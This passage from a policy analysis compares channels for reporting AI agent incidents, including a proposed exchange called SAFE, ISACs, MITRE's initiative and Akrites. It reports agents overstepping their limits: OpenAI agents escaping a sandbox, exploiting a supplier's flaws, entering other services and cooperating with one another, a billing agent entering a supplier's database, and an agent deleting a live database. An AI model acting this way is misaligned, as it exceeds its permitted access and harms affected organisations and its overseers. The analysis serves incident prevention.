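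A SAFE report may also reveal sensitive information about the affected organisation, such as that a supplier never changed a former employee's password, or which confidential files an agent opened. FS-ISAC's rules give control over sharing to the "originator", the member that submitted the information. If SAFE used the same rule, the agent's operator would decide who could see the affected organisation's confidential information. The affected organisation should have a say over how details about its own systems are shared, but not over the general lesson.

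The operator's position makes reporting less attractive, but the information it can supply should stay useful for longer. SAFE's deadlines would be too long for ordinary threat intelligence. IT-ISAC's *The 2026 Threat Shift* (2026) notes that technical indicators "spoil quickly", because attackers can move to new servers. If criminals abandoned half of their addresses every five days, only 44% would still be in use after six days, which is how long SAFE's limit of four business days can last with a weekend. Fewer than 2% would be in use after 30 days.

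A finding that passwords remain valid after an agent's task has ended stays useful until companies change how they issue passwords. SAFE can spend weeks on such a finding if it gets the cause right. But an agent incident can also produce information that soon goes out of date, such as a stolen password that still works or the address of a machine that the agent uses as a base. SAFE would need a separate and much faster way to share this information, or an arrangement with someone who already has one.

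### Whether sharing works

FS-ISAC's annual review describes some plausible successes. Two FS-ISAC reports about North Koreans seeking remote IT jobs under false identities helped one member identify a person who had applied for 12 technical roles at the firm. Another member used an FS-ISAC fraud-prevention guide to trace attacks to their source and stop them, after criminals had used malicious advertisements to take over customers' accounts, with losses of six or seven figures each time. The second case is encouraging for SAFE because the help came from general guidance rather than a list of addresses. But FS-ISAC chose both examples for a publication that promotes membership, and it does not report how often its alerts made no difference.

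Independent evidence is less favorable, especially for the government's service, AIS, which Homeland Security's inspector general has audited repeatedly. DHS OIG (2022) found that the number of participants grew during 2019 and 2020, by more than 15% among federal agencies and 13% among others, but that CISA made limited progress on the quality of the information.

Participation then fell by 56%, from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, according to The Record's report on the inspector general's 2024 audit. The auditors partly blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supplied data. They also found that information about the programme's funding was missing, which makes it hard to judge whether AIS was worth its cost. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that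 CISA attributed part of the drop to one federal partner that had stopped sharing.

A follow-up by DHS OIG found that the number of indicators recovered from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, mainly because of one private company, whose contributions accounted for 89%. If that is a share of the 2024 total, everyone else supplied about 1.1 million, hardly more than the year before. CISA had still not finalised its plans for AIS at the time.

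These audits measured participation and volume, not attacks prevented, so they cannot prove that AIS was useless, even at its lowest point. But they show that a large total can be misleading. If one company filed 89% of SAFE's reports, a search for recurring failures would mostly find that company's own repeated mistakes. SAFE should publish how many organisations contributed to each finding, which it could do without naming them.

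*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared the indicators that two leading threat-intelligence vendors sold to their customers. The vendors' indicators had almost no overlap with each other or with four large free feeds. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, one vendor was on average about a month behind the other.

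Low overlap could mean that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 addresses and have 30 in common. If each feed were an independent random sample of the addresses attackers use, there would be about 33,000 such addresses (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30), and the two feeds together would cover 6% of them. Vendors have different customers in different countries, so real feeds are not random samples, and this method probably exaggerates what they miss. Some of the listed addresses may also be harmless. The study still supports pooling information, because two companies with such different lists can learn a lot from each other, but it also suggests that a modest pool will miss most attacks.

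Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. The interviewees were less concerned about poor coverage than about saving analysts' time. SAFE may therefore help a busy security team more by sharing one tested setting that closes a common gap than by sharing 500 incident summaries. The study is six years old and concerns paid feeds, not ISACs, so its exact figures should not be applied to FS-ISAC or SAFE.

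### What an ISAC could do with an agent trace

An ISAC's usual process could do harm if applied carelessly to a trace. In the case of the billing agent that used a stored password to enter a supplier's database, software that extracts indicators would find the address the agent connected from and the account it used, both of which are legitimate. If the ISAC circulated the address as a threat, hundreds of firms might block the billing company, including some of that company's customers.

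Analysts would have to look for the agent's method instead. They could describe how it moved from one database to another and write a rule that raises an alert when one account opens databases belonging to two companies. STIX already has record types for vulnerabilities, attack patterns and recommended actions, but its incident record is little more than a placeholder in version 2.1, and there is no standard record for an agent's prompt or a human approval. SAFE and the ISACs could agree on an extension for these, which would be more useful than a separate format that existing security products could not read.

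Traces can also be too long for people to read without help from AI, as METR found at OpenAI. ISAC leaders are cautious about such tools. Pam Lindemoen of the retail ISAC warned at RSAC that AI analysis could break the "chain of custody" of threat data, the record of where it came from and who has handled it. She had seen no product that people trusted. An ISAC that received a full trace might therefore have too few staff to read it and not trust AI to analyze it.

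Some traces contain ordinary indicators, which an ISAC would be better equipped than SAFE to share. In July, OpenAI's agents used an outside machine. If an ISAC had circulated its address as soon as Hugging Face found it, the four other services the agents entered could have searched their logs for it. FS-ISAC now holds calls within hours of a major incident becoming public, while SAFE's shortest fixed deadline is 72 hours.

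### Duplicate or supplier

No ISAC appears to have responded publicly to SAFE. The nearest thing to a response is IT-ISAC's 2025 objection to a White House proposal for a new ISAC for AI threats. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued that AI is "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal", and that nobody had created separate ISACs for phishing or malware. It added that existing centres already discussed AI threats, knew their own sectors and had trusted ways of exchanging information with the government.

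IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a rival, but its argument is sound when applied to criminals' use of AI. If SAFE started collecting the addresses of servers behind AI-written phishing emails, it would duplicate the work of ISACs, probably more slowly. The argument does not apply to SAFE's main subject, companies whose own agents cause harm.

Dividing the work by sector also makes less sense for agents. SC Media's *Defend AI together or fail alone*, an opinion piece, points out that companies deploy agents built on similar models and connected to similar systems, so an incident at one can affect many others. A harness that fails to cancel passwords will do so in a hospital as well as a bank. Each sector's ISAC might see one case and treat it as a one-off, while a body that received all of them could recognise the pattern.

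The ISACs are much better placed to distribute the resulting advice. FS-ISAC alone has about 40 times as many member firms as the alliance lists, and many of them are the kind of customer the alliance lacks. SAFE could send each tested control to the National Council of ISACs, and each centre could then adapt it to its own members' systems. Anderson said in March that the council was considering a cross-sector working group on AI. The group's proposed subject was how ISACs themselves can use AI responsibly, but it would still be an obvious first contact for SAFE.

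Information could also travel in the other direction. For example, a bank might tell FS-ISAC that an unknown agent has made 400 failed logins, while a retailer tells SAFE that its own agent escaped from a test. By comparing times and addresses, the two bodies could discover that the reports concern the same event, even if the retailer had not yet identified the bank. They would need an agreement that kept each body's promises to those who report to it. FS-ISAC would first have to ask the bank for permission, and SAFE would have to keep the retailer's report from regulators attending as observers. Otherwise, the bank might lose some trust in FS-ISAC, and the retailer in SAFE.

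## Other channels for reporting AI incidents

The main reason given for creating SAFE was the Linux Foundation's statement that no "broadly adopted community framework" exists for sharing AI failures in confidence and learning from them. That statement needs checking, because companies can already report such failures to several bodies besides the ISACs. Most of these channels do only part of what such a framework would do, but one, run by the American non-profit MITRE, comes fairly close to doing all of it.

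### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories that members may share: flaws in frontier models, such as prompts that defeat their safeguards; threats from people trying to access or manipulate the models; and dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models and preparing for incidents.

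According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. It calls the first year's results promising but gives no figures or examples of flaws that the sharing helped fix.

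An agent's break-in at another company would fit the third category, since it shows both autonomy and hacking skill. But the reasons it succeeded might not fit any category, because a misconfigured test network or a decision to let a run continue after an alert is not a flaw in the model.

The July intrusion was a fair test of the agreement because OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI published its role in the intrusion. OpenAI did so within a day of discovering that role, which left little time for the Forum's channel to work, and it is not known whether OpenAI used the channel. But in late May, OpenAI's staff had noticed an agent using the internet without permission. If they had told the Forum's other members then, Anthropic would have had a reason to search its records almost two months earlier.

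The Forum's executive director was arguing against new channels before SAFE appeared. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including developers' direct contacts with the US government, because building on trusted relationships is faster than setting up new institutions. Although he runs one of these channels, his advice is sensible for its six members, but it does not help an insurer or a retailer whose agent goes wrong. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so ordinary users of agents may wait a long time to be included.

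The Forum also argues in its brief that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than mandatory ones, whereas SAFE would require its members to report some near misses. The Forum adds that reporting deadlines should not assume a company has already found the root cause, which bears on SAFE's call for an analysis of control failures within 30 days.

### A government centre that has not opened

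The US government planned a channel with a wider membership. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), the proposal that IT-ISAC objected to. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and the Department of Homeland Security. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. There is no sign that the centre has opened since.

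The administration may have shifted its focus to a newer body, the White House's AI task force. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relays a Reuters report that a US task force, presumably the same one, met on 12 November to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators.

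Companies can already tell the government about AI incidents without an AI-ISAC. CISA (2025) published a playbook explaining how its industry partners can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA does with that information. It is not clear how many partners have done so.

The AI-ISAC has not opened yet, and if it does, it might not accept the reports that SAFE is meant to collect. The Action Plan describes the AI-ISAC's subject as "AI-security threat information and intelligence", which suggests evidence about attackers. NIST's *AI Incident Management* is closer to SAFE's subject. NIST plans one set of recommendations on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. The second would cover an agent that enters a supplier's database without any outside interference. But NIST is writing advice on how to respond to incidents,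 and is not offering to receive reports of them.

### MITRE's confidential exchange

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. In 2024, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense added an AI Incident Sharing initiative through a programme supported by 16 of the centre's member organisations, according to Sundar (2025). Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE then shares protected, anonymised data with a group of trusted contributors. Reporting is voluntary, but companies have a reason to contribute because submitting an incident puts an organisation forward for membership of that group.

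SecurityWeek reports that the initiative uses the STIX format, which existing security products can read, and that MITRE expanded ATLAS with new case studies and ways to reduce the harm from attacks. MITRE therefore already collects AI incidents in confidence and publishes defensive guidance. It does not seem to have published how many incidents the group has shared or whether the sharing has prevented any attacks.

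SAFE's drafters must have known about MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, because CrowdStrike helped write the draft and is also one of the initiative's collaborators. Security On Screen's *Cato Networks joins MITRE AI Incident Sharing Initiative* also lists Microsoft, FS-ISAC, several banks and the hospital company HCA Healthcare as collaborators. The Open Secure AI Alliance has very few banks or hospital companies among its members. The Linux Foundation's announcement of SAFE doesn't mention MITRE's initiative, but explaining why it was not enough would have strengthened the case for SAFE.

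One reasonable explanation is that MITRE's initiative grew out of a catalogue of attacks, so its natural contributor is a company that has been attacked. Another is that its form seems to predate the current concern with agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of 23 experts and concluded that no security reporting standard exists for AI agents. It classifies MITRE's earlier work as covering AI systems in general. For agents, it proposes also recording what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which other agents it delegated work to, and the messages between agents.

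The paper supports the drafters' claim that there is no standard, but it is mainly about agents that attackers have compromised. It distinguishes security reporting, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety reporting, which protects outsiders from the AI system. SAFE would have to cover both, because a member filing its initial report on an incident would often not know whether an attacker had steered its agent.

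A community framework for sharing AI incidents in confidence exists, so the drafters' statement is defensible mainly because of the words "broadly adopted". That framework lacks SAFE's duty to report, its deadlines and its requirement to warn affected organisations, which are the parts of SAFE that companies will find hardest to accept.

### Akrites, and why a software flaw is not an agent incident

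The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, another confidential scheme, on 25 June, less than six weeks before it published the SAFE draft. Akrites coordinates the repair of vulnerabilities in important open-source software. Its founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three developers whose absence from the alliance attracted most comment. Nvidia, Cisco and Red Hat, which belong to SAFE's drafting group, are also founding members.

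Someone who finds a flaw can report it to a shared response team, which works with the volunteers or companies that maintain the software and controls when the flaw becomes public. If a critical program has no active maintainer, Akrites will repair it. Founding members promise engineers, expertise and money, but the announcement does not mention a duty to report flaws.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whereas an incident is something that has happened. Suppose one version of an open-source harness has a bug that lets anyone run commands on the machine by sending the harness a file with a certain name. Every copy of that version has the bug, and a researcher can demonstrate it on her own laptop without harming anyone. Once the maintainer fixes the code, everyone who installs the new version is safe from that bug.

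The billing agent's intrusion was different because the harness, the password system and the supplier's database all worked as their makers intended. The harm came from how the company had combined them, and another company could make the same mistake even with the latest version of everything. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents choose tools and data while they run, so the conditions that produce an incident may never have existed during development or testing. A researcher might therefore be unable to reproduce the incident, and the best evidence would be the trace from when it happened.

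A single event can involve both product flaws and decisions by the people overseeing an agent. In July, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a supplier's product and used them to reach the internet. A vulnerability programme was the right place to report the flaws, because the supplier could fix them. But other companies would not have learned from the fix that OpenAI's responders had let the run continue after an alert.

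Akrites does not appear to have published results yet. In its launch statement, Varun Badhwar, head of the security company Endor Labs, a founding member, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source vulnerabilities validated in recent months had been patched. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants Akrites to count the patches companies install rather than the patches it publishes. SAFE would benefit from a similar count of how many members have adopted a recommended control.

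The participation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shows that they will cooperate confidentially with Nvidia on security. It is weaker evidence that they would join SAFE, because a company loses little by reporting a bug in someone else's code.

### Public records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor cover almost any kind of AI failure, from a chatbot's harmful advice to an agent's break-in. Anyone can submit incidents to the database anonymously, while the OECD's monitor draws largely on news reports. Neither can compel a company to contribute, and both publish what they collect.

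Researchers use these records. Pustozerova and colleagues, for example, charted the growth in incidents with the OECD's data. The records' weakness is the incidents they miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the public mostly hears about dramatic failures, such as a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database. It finds no organization that collects the subtler failures companies regularly discover internally. SAFE's drafters say much the same, and the paper has no evident connection to the alliance.

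Public records can still reveal a recurring control failure. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents and found that 19 involved open outgoing network connections. The SAFE draft reportedly recommends blocking these by default, so public evidence supports one of the draft's best-known remedies without a confidential exchange. However, the figure of 19 probably overstates how common the problem is. Incidents that affect strangers are the most likely to become public, and an agent usually needs an outgoing connection to affect a stranger.

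In nine of the same review's 22 cases, the public record does not show whether the agent could have completed its task without going out of bounds. This matters because an impossible task calls for a different remedy from a merely inconvenient limit. The review recommends that every incident report state this, along with whether the agent had a way to stop or ask for help, how many agents took part, and when the event happened, was detected and was disclosed. SAFE's reported evidence list would cover some of these items, but not whether the task could have been completed within bounds.

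### A proposed centre for outside researchers

Outside researchers often find problems that a company has missed, but they may have no suitable place to report them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would file one standard report, and the centre would send it to every developer, hosting service or government agency that needed it. The public would see the report once those responsible had had time to act. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules.

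The case for a single centre is that AI systems can share flaws, so a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat a competitor's. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that recipients rarely pass reports on. A researcher may therefore have to fill in a dozen forms, with between seven and 53 fields each. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

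The centre does not exist yet, but the group has built a tool that could do part of its work. FLARE-AI can produce a machine-readable report from as few as six pieces of information, and it accepts reports of incidents as well as flaws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative described it in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center has long handled software vulnerabilities, sees FLARE-AI as a possible link to the AI vulnerability clearinghouse that recent federal initiatives have called for.

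SAFE could ask to receive reports submitted through FLARE-AI. One of FLARE-AI's lead authors works at Hugging Face, and the group consulted Nvidia, so SAFE's drafters would not need an introduction. Victims such as Hugging Face could then send one report to SAFE and the main model developers at the same time. However, researchers and victims can see only part of an incident, because only the operator has records of the agent's task and who saw the earlier alerts.

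### What companies publish on their own

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other AI companies followed with reports of worrying events of their own, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that some of these had previously been undiscovered or undisclosed.

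These publications are probably the most productive channel so far, since one of them led Anthropic to search its own records. They reach companies that would never join an exchange, and outsiders can check parts of them. As with aviation reports, the number of published cases does not measure how often incidents occur.

The company also decides when to publish and whom to tell first. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). SAFE's duty to warn affected organisations as soon as possible is meant for such cases, but it would have applied to OpenAI only if the company had been a member.

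Matias and Zhang are more worried about open models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) that changes its strategy as it spreads. Developers don't monitor models running on other people's machines, so they could not publish an account of such a worm, and the criminal who released it would not report it to SAFE.

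### What an outside investigator can add

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

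An outsider can ask questions that the company did not think to ask, or preferred not to. OpenAI's first statement on the July intrusion did not explain how its agents had worked together. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported as new information that the agents had communicated and collaborated. A company that believed one agent had escaped would tell others to strengthen their sandboxes. If it knew that hundreds of agents had cooperated, it would also tell them to look for shared accounts and message boards.

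An investigator with access to the raw records can also check how the company chose its cases. A self-report describes the runs that someone flagged, but the investigator can sample the others at random or look for runs in which the agent found the same weakness and stopped. If 40 agents found the same stored password and only one used it, the password still needs replacing, but comparing the runs may also show why that agent behaved differently. If the agreement covers the company's own conduct, the investigator can also compare what staff said with the times of the alerts. METR's study of the July intrusion did not cover the company's conduct.

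METR now works inside both companies, so it may be the first to notice a failure they share. Its confidentiality terms will determine whether it can tell either company. SAFE could offer evaluators a way to report a control failure without naming the company, but the two companies would have to agree to this in their contracts, and neither belongs to the alliance.

Embedded evaluators are also few, and only the largest developers can offer them much to study. Other companies, such as a furniture maker, are unlikely to host evaluators from METR. GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that OpenAI notified the EU's authorities of the July intrusion, but that EU rules did not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons routinely. SAFE's joint reviews would be a modest substitute, because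 the reviewers would come from outside the company, even if they had to rely on the information it gave them.

### Where SAFE would fit

SAFE would be most useful to companies that run agents without developing frontier models. These companies cannot join the Forum and have no resident evaluators. They could report an intrusion by their own agent to MITRE or publish an account of it, but neither route requires them to warn the victim or includes a review of which safeguards failed.

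For the largest developers, SAFE would overlap much more with what they already do. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If that body also collected incident reports, SAFE would be even less likely to receive any about failures in the developers' own tests.

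SAFE could avoid some duplication by sending reports of software flaws to Akrites, which has the same host, and by agreeing on a common report format with MITRE. A company whose incident involved a flaw, an intrusion and a criminal could then file one report and let the recipients divide it up. The table shows where four kinds of event could currently be reported.

| Event | Example | Channels open now | What SAFE would add |
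|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A bug in an open-source harness lets outsiders run commands | The software's maintainer; Akrites for critical open-source software; CERT's coordination centre | Little, except a warning if an agent has already exploited the flaw |
| Agent's unauthorised intrusion | A billing agent enters a supplier's database | MITRE's form; publication by the company; the Forum, for its six members | A duty to report, a warning to the supplier and a review of the failed safeguards |
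| Near miss in testing | A retailer's agent makes 400 failed logins at a payment company | The Forum, for its members; evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic; MITRE's form, though it was not designed for this | A natural place for the retailer to report, if the draft's unpublished rule on near misses covers the case |
| Criminal use of an agent | A gang uses an agent to steal a bank's passwords | The bank's ISAC, CISA and the police; MITRE, if the gang attacked an AI system | Little, unless the gang took over a member's agent |
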